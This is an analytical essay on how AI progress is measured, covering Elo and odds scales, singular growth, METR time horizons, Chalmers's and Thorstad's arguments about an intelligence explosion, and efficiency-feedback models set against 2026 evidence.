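A chess player's Elo rating goes up after a win and down after a loss, by more when the result is a surprise. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the rating is the logarithm of a more basic number, the player's strength. Leaving out draws, the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths, so a player with a strength of 3 wins three games for every one lost to a player with a strength of 1. A lead of 400 Elo points means ten times the strength.

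Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year. Its odds of winning are 10 to 1 after four years, 100 to 1 after eight, and 1,000 to 1 after twelve. These odds mean it wins about 91%, 99% and 99.9% of its games, almost the same figures as for the office systems.

Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo. Some papers contrast this with faster growth in other areas of AI, but Ord points out that they could equally call this progress exponential if they measured the programs' odds of beating a fixed player.

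### Growth that survives a change of scale

One kind of growth doesn't depend on whether we take logarithms. In singular growth, a quantity would reach infinity at a finite time. Suppose an AI system's score is 1 divided by the number of years left until a certain date:

| Time left | Score | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.1 | −1 |
| 1 year | 1 | 0 |
| 5 weeks | 10 | 1 |
| 4 days | 100 | 2 |
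| 9 hours | 1,000 | 3 |

The logarithm goes up by only 1 per row, but each row takes about a tenth as long as the one before. So the logarithm also passes every finite number before the date arrives.

Ord calls two measures similar if, whenever one grows without bound, the other does too. Elo ratings and playing strengths are similar in this sense. If one of two similar measures reaches infinity at a certain time, the other reaches it at the same time, so researchers looking for singular growth don't have to agree on which to use.

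Other fast growth can stop being faster than exponential when the scale changes. A score that goes 2, 16, 512, 65,536 is growing faster than exponentially, because it multiplies by 8, then by 32, then by 128. Its base-2 logarithm goes 1, 4, 9, 16, which is slower than exponential. If AI progress followed this pattern, a warning that it had become faster than exponential would be true of the score but not of its logarithm.

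This makes singular growth the better-defined idea, but it is hard to detect, because a curve heading for infinity can look the same for years as one heading for a very high plateau. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth unless we make strong assumptions about how growth will continue.

### Infinite scores

Two measures aren't similar if one has a ceiling and the other doesn't. A success rate can't go above 100%, but the number of tasks completed per failure can grow without limit. A pocket calculator that never gets two-digit sums wrong already has an infinite score for sums per failure, so an infinite score isn't alarming in itself.

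Ord compares this to a puzzle in physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained two infinities, one at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return, and one at the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity at the horizon came from their choice of coordinates, and that no change of coordinates would remove the one at the centre. They call the first a coordinate singularity and the second an essential singularity.

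Some measures of AI could therefore reach infinity without anything impossible happening. This is most likely for narrow measures, which can keep rising while an AI system still lacks important abilities. But we can't distinguish the two kinds of singularity as cleanly as physicists did. They had a theory of gravity that predicted what would happen to a falling object whatever coordinates they used, and we have no comparable theory of intelligence. The best we can do is check whether another reasonable measure of the same progress stays finite.

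### Intelligence with a ceiling

In theory, a program that could search every possible chess game to the end would play perfectly. Hutter assigns this program an intelligence of 1 and supposes that the best program at time t has an intelligence of t. On this scale, intelligence rises steadily toward its maximum, with no intelligence explosion. But if we measure intelligence as 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, the programs score 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99, and the score goes to infinity as the time approaches 1. The same formula converts a success rate into tasks per failure.

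Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible. On that scale, raising a program's score by 0.001 always makes it slightly more intelligent, and a program that plays perfectly is 1,000 times as intelligent as one that scores 0.001, not infinitely more intelligent. However, he doesn't say how to measure I, and the other scale is sometimes more informative. For example, two programs might play perfectly except that one makes a losing mistake in every 1,000th game and the other in every 10,000th. If perfect play leads to a draw, both would draw at least 99.9% of their games against a perfect opponent. But if they played each other, the second would win about ten games for every one it lost.

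This bears on whether intelligence can explode under Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure. No agent can score higher than AIXI, so at face value it can't. Hutter replies that among agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survives or gains power, much as a split second can decide a race. He admits the analogy is weak, but the two chess programs suggest he could be right. When opponents are nearly perfect, the ratio of their mistakes can matter far more than the difference in their scores.

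A scale with a maximum can still allow an intelligence explosion, which Hutter defines as rapid growth far beyond the human level, not necessarily infinite growth. If people scored 0.01 and AIXI scored 0.9, machines could rise to 0.8 in a year, but if people scored 0.85, machines could never get more than slightly ahead on this scale. Hutter doubts that we are so close to the top but can't rule it out. He notes that behaviour that once looked irrational often turns out to make sense given what the person wanted. Nobody can calculate the human score, and it would change with the choice of reference machine.

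Some limits on performance exist whatever scale we use. Once a program plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, no opponent can beat it, and giving it an infinite score wouldn't let it do anything new.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known evidence of exponential progress in AI is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

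METR first pays professionals to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years of relevant experience on average. An AI agent then tries the same tasks, and METR fits the kind of curve that Epoch uses for its index. The logarithm of t, the time a person needs, takes the place of a benchmark's difficulty, and the logarithm of h, the agent's horizon, takes the place of a model's capability:

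chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(log h − log t)))

If an agent's horizon is four hours and the slope α is 0.6, with logarithms to base 2, it has a 77% chance of success on one-hour tasks, 65% on two-hour tasks and 35% on eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is about 48 minutes.

In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 131 days since 2023, or sevenfold growth a year.

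#### Hours or doublings

The horizon grows exponentially in hours, but METR's formula uses its logarithm, log h, which rises in a straight line when the horizon doubles regularly. Gregory Lewis's *General capability* points out that a model's horizon doubles with roughly every extra 6% of METR's tasks it completes. A steady rise in the number of tasks completed therefore becomes exponential growth in hours.

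Treating hours as the true scale of capability has strange consequences. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. The step between them would therefore be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. In doublings, that step was 1.3, while getting from one minute to Opus 4.5 took 8.2, which is easier to believe. (The figure for Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a range of 5 to 66 hours.)

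Lewis suggests that time horizons grow exponentially because of how people do tasks. Someone with ordinary school mathematics can answer a times-table question faster than a child who has to work it out, but might need weeks with a textbook to solve a problem that would take a doctoral student an afternoon. If the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty, any learner who improves steadily will show exponential growth in time horizon. This seems plausible, though one could argue that hours are the scale that matters because employers pay for time.

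Doublings of the time horizon aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

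#### Who does the timing

The horizon also depends on the people METR compares AI with. Lewis notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the hired professionals at tasks taken from METR's code. If METR had timed people ten times as fast on every task, all the horizons would be a tenth as long, but the doubling time would be the same.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the online writer ErnestScribbler (2026) found much the same pattern after allowing for uncertainty in the human times. No version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would lengthen or shorten the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be biased if METR's most skilled people timed the hardest tasks, because those tasks would look too short and growth would look too slow.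 ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

#### Horizons on real work

OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks imply a much shorter horizon than 27 hours. If we treat its two groups of tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long and apply METR's formula, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, doubling every 19 months. All these estimates are rough, especially those for the 80% horizon, because they extend the curve far below the shortest tasks in the data.

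In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. He thinks the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success has grown much more slowly than METR's trend predicts. METR chooses self-contained, clearly specified tasks, and compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee could do in two hours, not someone who already knows the project. The horizon also depends on the required success rate, because an agent can get much better at long tasks while still failing many short ones.

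### What an infinite horizon would show

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. Its chance of finishing a task falls to 50% when the task is 69 hours long, and this length is its time horizon. If the chance of a mistake is 0.1%, the horizon is 693 hours, and if the agent never makes a fatal mistake, the horizon is infinite. The horizon grows without limit because of how it is defined, while the success rate for each hour only rises from 99% to 99.9% to 100%.

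Ord takes an infinite horizon to mean perfect reliability at the benchmark's kinds of task, whatever their length. This slightly overstates what an infinite horizon implies. An agent that completed 60% of tasks of every length would also have an infinite 50% horizon, because its success rate would never fall to 50%.

An agent with an infinite time horizon would be very useful, since it could do years of routine computer work without supervision. But it might not be able to keep learning or have original ideas, and it might need far more examples than a person to pick up a new skill. Other systems could solve much harder problems with less computation. Some achievements don't fit on the scale. For example, an average physicist in 1915 might never have discovered general relativity, however much time they had.

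A longer horizon also doesn't mean an agent works faster. Ord therefore doubts that growth in time horizons would drive singular growth, which in his model requires each round of improvement to take less time than the last.

### Reasons to prefer one scale

Odds of winning are a natural scale for games because winning is the point of playing, but they work less well elsewhere. Lewis illustrates this with Alice, who is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect a difference of 1% will nearly always hire her, while one who notices only differences of 50% will choose her little more than half the time. Her odds of being chosen over Bob therefore depend on the employer, though her work is the same in both cases. Odds can be a poor measure even in chess. The best programs would never lose to a human, mostly because they don't make clear mistakes, so their odds are effectively infinite,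 but few people would call them infinitely better at chess.

Money has a true zero and measures something people care about. Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad summary of AI progress. A company that will pay twice as much for a new model shows how much it values the improvement. But prices depend on more than ability. If ten companies offered equally good translation programs, competition would push the price down without making the programs any worse. In contests where the winner takes nearly all the rewards, the best competitor can earn many times as much as someone almost as good.

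A third option is to measure the resources a system needs to match a given performance. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and human workers achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and people are better value above it. METR tested six models on a public project in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human work cost about $2,500 per 1% gain in speed, and the agents' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

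The expenditure horizon puts wages, computing and results into a single unit, but only for one project. It would also become infinite if an agent were just 1% cheaper than people at every budget, because people would never become the better deal.

Effective compute avoids prices by measuring how much computation a model needs to match an earlier one. If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation, it is ten times as efficient, and this is a genuine ratio. But the new method would not necessarily produce a model ten times as capable with the original amount of computation. Ord adds that even unlimited effective compute might not be enough for tasks whose results no program can reliably grade, because much recent progress has relied on training with answers that computers can check.

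In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure of intelligence based on prediction. A language model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. OpenAI uses the logarithm of perplexity, which here is 3 bits. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz welcomes the proposal but notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Perplexity describes a model before it is trained to reason, so it misses most of what OpenAI's models gained in those years. Ord worries that even the shape of OpenAI's graph may come from how the company made its measurements, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

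Early thermometers had a milder version of this problem, because mercury and alcohol don't expand in quite the same way as they warm. Scientists eventually found laws of heat that gave a temperature scale independent of any liquid. Lewis thinks a similar theory of intelligence is possible but a long way off. METR's horizon and Epoch's index are correlated, but they share nearly the same formula, so they don't confirm each other the way two different thermometers would. Both show progress speeding up in 2024, around when harder tests of reasoning replaced easier ones. If the harder tests separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady progress would appear to accelerate on both measures.

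## The argument that machine intelligence will grow explosively

People who expect an intelligence explosion usually argue from a mechanism as well as a trend. The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed humans at every intellectual activity could design better machines than any human can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good wrongly expected the first such machine by 2000, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.

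### Good's argument in numbered premises

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) states the argument's premises explicitly. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
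3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

"Soon" can mean within decades, and AI itself may take centuries. Each premise also assumes that nothing, such as a war or a decision to halt research, stops intelligent systems from using their abilities.

Chalmers supports premise 1 partly by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to do it much faster. Premise 2 relies on people usually being able to improve a program or training method once they have it. The premise would fail if humans were already about as intelligent as anything can be, which he finds unlikely.

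Good's mechanism supports premise 3. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its makers. If it is also 10% better at designing intelligent machines, it can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. This assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, 49 generations of 10% increases are enough to reach it.

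He accepts that the thesis might be false. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The machines would keep improving forever but never get more than about 21% above where they started.

### Which premises need a ratio scale

The steps of the argument make different demands on a measure of intelligence:

| Step | What it compares | Scale needed |
|---|---|---|
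| Premises 1 and 2 | Whether a machine is above or below a human | Ordinal |
| Definition of AI++ | The gap from human to machine and the gap from mouse to human | Interval |
| AI++ as 100 times human intelligence | Multiples of human intelligence | Ratio |
| Proportionality thesis | Percentage gains in intelligence and in design ability | Ratio |

It is hard to place systems with very different abilities on even an ordinal scale, and harder to place them on a ratio scale. Suppose four generations of machines score 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Each is ten times as intelligent as the last, as we would expect from the proportionality thesis. If we take base-10 logarithms, the scores become 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the gains are 100%, 50% and 33%, so the thesis now seems to be failing although the machines haven't changed.

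Walsh raises this as a quibble about exponential growth in general. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure on which it fails. He responds by allowing only measures that agree well enough with our intuitions. This doesn't help much, because our intuitions are mostly about which of two things is more intelligent, not by how much. Nearly everyone would put a human above a mouse, but few people have any intuition about whether the human is ten times as intelligent or ten thousand times.

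The same difficulty affects Chalmers's evidence for the thesis. He says that relatively small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing important. But we have no unit of measurement by which Turing's advantage in ability was small and the difference in what he designed was large. The computer could equally be evidence that his advantage was enormous.

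### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers also offers a version of the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. It replaces intelligence with two more specific abilities, G and H. G is an ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of the same ability. H is an ability we care about, such as scientific reasoning. If G keeps amplifying itself and H rises with it, both will grow explosively.

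The two links in this argument differ in strength. Chalmers requires the highest G a system can build into a successor to strictly track the system's own G. If one system has 1.1 times the G of another, it must be able to build a successor with at least 1.1 times the G of the other's best successor. This restates the proportionality thesis, so G must be measured on a ratio scale.

He requires only that H loosely track G, which means that for any level of H, however high, some level of G guarantees it. This remains true if we square H or take its logarithm. The condition fails if H has a ceiling, as a success rate does.

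This is an improvement because the argument now needs only a ratio scale for one ability that can be used to increase itself, rather than one scale for everything called intelligence. But whether the explosion would matter depends on how G and H are connected. Machines might become far better at programming without becoming much better at settling wars. Chalmers calls the connection a substantive open question, although he suspects that enough abilities would rise together to make the explosion interesting. He thinks the most likely obstacle is that people, or the machines themselves, will choose not to build the next generation.

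One could avoid scales by naming a milestone, such as a machine that does in a week what a large laboratory does in ten years. The claim would then be that a chain of machines, each able to build the next, eventually reaches that milestone. But proportionality was supposed to be the reason to believe the chain gets that far, and without it we would need another.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that general intelligence exists and that machines may come close to the human level, but he doubts the claims about growth. Those claims require intelligence to keep growing at an extraordinary rate through many powers of ten. He thinks this needs much better evidence than a remark about Turing, who worked when the easiest discoveries in computing were still available.

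Part of the problem is that "accelerating growth" is ambiguous. If a quantity goes from 1 to 2 to 4, its second gain is larger in absolute terms, but both gains are 100%. Exponential growth therefore accelerates only in the absolute sense, and it can be slow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Most models of an intelligence explosion instead use hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. In a model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18.

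Hyperbolic curves that fitted past data well have made bad predictions before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population data and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and population growth had slowed long before it.

#### Linear gains from exponential computing

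Thorstad's most direct argument about measurement uses a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power used had grown exponentially, while performance had improved only linearly. If performance is a fair guide to intelligence, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow much faster than exponentially.

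For chess and Go, this depends on the choice of scale. The survey used Elo ratings, but the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad invites defenders of the explosion argument to supply metrics that rise exponentially, and those odds and METR's time horizon are two examples. But choosing a scale on which progress is exponential doesn't establish that intelligence itself has grown exponentially.

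His objection still holds where both the resources used and the result are measured in units that people care about. Suppose each extra day of reliable storm warning takes ten times as much computing. A coastal town cares about the number of days, and any sensible scale would count each day equally. Taking the exponential of that number would make the progress look faster without giving anyone more time to leave.

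Thorstad makes a related point about hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent. He asks anyone who believes this to explain what kind of intelligence they mean, and why so much more of it should make a machine a proportionately better designer. This seems to me his strongest point, because no one can answer it by rescaling. Anyone who measures intelligence by the number of transistors has to defend that particular scale.

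#### Harder ideas

He also objects that good ideas get harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that pace took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

Whether research productivity fell also depends on the unit. It fell if we count doublings per researcher. But the number of transistors on a chip grew by a factor of about three million over the period, so the yearly gain in transistors per unit of research effort rose by a factor of more than 100,000. Which count matters for an explosion depends on how much the extra transistors help with the next round of research, which neither count includes.

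### Doing a task and getting better at learning

Walsh objects that the argument confuses the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, made programs much better at recognising speech, but people still had to make the improvements to deep learning itself. Humans, similarly, can get better at a particular task much more easily than they can get better at learning, and average performance on IQ tests has risen only slowly over the past century.

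This was a good objection in 2016, when AI systems recognised speech and objects. It is weaker now that they write code and run experiments for the companies that train them, because these tasks are part of improving AI. But the distinction still matters for measurement, because someone still has to show that a higher score on a set of coding problems leads to better training methods. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data consist mainly of benchmarks, which may not reflect how much of AI research is now automated.

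### A weaker claim

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson answer Thorstad and other critics in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They separate a strong hypothesis, which makes the demanding claims about growth that Thorstad attacks, from a weak one, which predicts a period of rapid progress after AI becomes able to contribute to AI research. They think the weak hypothesis is nearly as worrying for safety, has better arguments for it, and is much less vulnerable to the objections.

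Ord gives an example of rapid progress that doesn't involve a new kind of growth. Suppose AI makes research ten times as fast and changes nothing else. Milestones that human researchers would have reached in 5, 10 and 20 years would arrive after six months, one year and two years. Society would have a tenth of the time to adjust to each.

The factor of ten doesn't depend on how we measure intelligence. We could score the milestones 1, 2 and 3 or 10, 100 and 1,000, and they would still arrive in a tenth of the time. This makes a speed-up much easier to define than a growth rate for intelligence, since we only have to agree on when AI has reached each milestone.

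*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a unit of this kind, estimating a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. The unit is hard to measure once AI is helping, because nobody can observe how fast humans would have progressed alone. Researchers have to extrapolate from earlier years, and the result depends on which years they choose.

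### Replacing intelligence with efficiency

The strong hypothesis still needs a quantity whose growth speeds up its own further growth. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's model, like several others, provides one by counting AI workers rather than measuring their intelligence. The key quantity is computational efficiency, the amount of AI work done per unit of computing power. Like effective compute, it has a ratio scale, at least for a fixed job.

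Ord traces the central equation to the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra researchers help. Ord takes it to be at most 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is greater than zero and sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, A therefore grows more slowly than exponentially.

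Now suppose AI does all the research. The amount of labour is the computing power available for research, C, multiplied by efficiency:

L = C × A

Putting this into the first equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If λ equals β, the last exponent is 1 and growth is exponential. If λ is greater than β, efficiency grows faster than exponentially and approaches infinity in a finite time, even if the number of chips stays fixed. Better software acts as a larger workforce, and if this speeds up research more than the increasing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last.

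*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies this model with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the central estimates from a September 2026 working paper by Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and 20 others. When efficiency doubles, the extra labour makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but new ideas are also harder to find, which cuts that speed roughly in half. The next doubling therefore takes about 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next two take 3.4 and 2.6, and infinitely many doublings fit into 19 months. The working paper treats this infinity as the point where the model breaks down, and Li and colleagues say their dates are not forecasts.

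A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas Ord's reasoning about duplicated work would put λ at 1 or below. If λ were 1 and β were still 1.01, growth would be slightly slower than exponential. The model predicts an explosion only if the ratio λ/β is above 1, and researchers have to estimate that ratio from rough data. One estimate that Kirk-Giannini and Davidson use has a 90% range of 0.82 to 2.42.

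#### Copies and computers

Doubling the copies of a program may not double the research labour. Copies share the same blind spots, and asking one chatbot the same question five times doesn't make the answer five times as good. But a company could give each copy a different question. It might even gain by copying, because the thousandth engineer it hires is probably worse than the first, while the thousandth copy of an excellent engineer is just as good. It seems reasonable to guess that labour grows in proportion to the number of copies when there are few of them, but this is doubtful when there are millions.

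Researchers also need computers for their experiments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) considers a case in which computing power has twice the weight of labour in producing research. Doubling labour without adding computing power then increases total research input by only 26%. This cuts the effective returns to about a third, which puts them below the level needed for an explosion.

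Progress in AI could still generate money for more computers. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add a second feedback loop, in which higher economic output funds further research, and include links between different areas of research. They find that with both kinds of feedback, automation can offset diminishing returns. However, the economic feedback is slower than the software feedback because it requires building chips and power stations.

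#### An efficiency explosion

Ord points out that all of this models an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. The AI workers become cheaper and more numerous, but the equations don't make any of them more intelligent, much as adding insiders to Hutter's simulated society doesn't improve the individuals.

He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the workers could also design a more intelligent successor, and would presumably do so when that was more useful. This is a reasonable claim about how much research gets done, but it doesn't establish how fast intelligence would rise. Modelling that would bring back the problem of choosing a scale.

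### The time each improvement takes

The equations treat progress as continuous, as if every small improvement took effect immediately. Real improvements come in cycles, in which a company trains a model, uses it to help develop a better one, and then trains that one. Ord calls the length of a cycle the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can be singular.

If every cycle takes six months, there are only 20 cycles in ten years. Each adds a finite amount, so the total improvement is finite, however large each one is. The same is true if cycles get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, even a minute.

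Singular growth requires infinitely many cycles in a finite time, so the cycles must shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total length to be finite. If they take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, they all fit into one year. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but too slowly. About 12,000 fit into the first ten years, and no finite period is long enough for all of them.

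Under Ord's theorem, a measure reaches infinity at a finite time exactly when the cycle times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. The size of each improvement matters little. Adding one point per cycle is enough if the cycles shrink fast enough. If they don't, even multiplying the score by a trillion every cycle won't bring it to infinity in a finite time.

Chalmers describes a case that meets both conditions. Suppose a machine takes two years to build a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. Because speed doubles with each generation, the successor needs only one year for the next step, the one after that needs six months, and infinitely many generations fit within four years. If only intelligence increased and each step still took two years, there would be two generations in that time.

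Nobody expects cycles to shrink to zero. According to Ord, replacing the most advanced chip-printing machines can take decades, and improving the first stage of a model's training takes months. An agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but he thinks it would soon run out of useful changes if the model inside stayed the same. Checking also takes time. Li and colleagues mention that OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematical manuscripts the day after releasing them, because of a sign error.

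Ord therefore expects growth in any explosion to speed up while AI shortens the cycles, continue at a fast exponential rate once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off as the technology approaches some limit.

Li and colleagues find that any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it in research prevents their model from reaching infinity, but growth could still be alarmingly fast. With the September paper's estimates, the total number of doublings eventually grows by about 39% over each period as long as the delay. If the delay is three months, the total nearly quadruples each year, so efficiency that had doubled ten times would have doubled about 37 times in total a year later.

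### Evidence from 2026

Efficiency is already rising quickly. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed budget buys 13 times as many AI workers of a given standard after one year and 169 times as many after two. This growth rate is better defined than any growth rate for intelligence itself, because the score stays fixed and nobody has to decide how much better one score is than another.

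The figure is still an average over very different cases. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that costs were falling 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another. Prices can also fall because chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits, neither of which makes the software more efficient.

If costs fall 13-fold every year, they halve about every 3.2 months. This is exponential but not explosive, because the rate stays constant. The efficiency models predict a rising rate, perhaps 20-fold one year and 40-fold the next. The falling price of last year's abilities also doesn't measure how quickly new ones will appear.

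OpenAI reports more direct evidence of AI's part in research. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the humans worked. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices.

These figures show a rapid change in how OpenAI works, but they measure running time rather than research labour. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends them finding a better training method. If an agent did as much research in a day as a person, OpenAI would have 4.1 times as much research labour as its staff alone, and with λ at 1.40 its progress would be about seven times as fast. METR estimated a speed-up of about two for Anthropic, though the two companies may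 differ. Probably either agents do much less research in a day than people, or λ is lower than 1.40, or both.

Faster progress wouldn't prove that AI was the cause. To work out AI's share, researchers also have to estimate the contributions of human researchers and of the computing power used in training (METR, 2026). That computing power is growing fast, with spending on computing rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. METR adds that the measure also lags, because an acceleration shows up only after someone has built the better model.

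More data may not settle the argument. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that people with different expectations also make different assumptions about how AI research works, so they can interpret the same result differently. If a thousand new agents joined the research, someone who thinks experiments are the bottleneck would expect them to spend their time waiting for computers, while someone who thinks ideas are the bottleneck would expect a large number of discoveries.

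Even an observer with ideal data would need time to tell an accelerating process from a steady exponential one. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements the observer would have to see to do so with a 5% chance of error either way. If each improvement raises efficiency by 10%, their formula gives about 29 with the September paper's estimates. By then efficiency would have grown 16-fold, and about two-thirds of the time until the date at which the model reaches infinity would have passed. This assumes the observer sees every improvement as it happens and already knows how fast a steady process would produce them. People outside the companies see only the models that the companies release.
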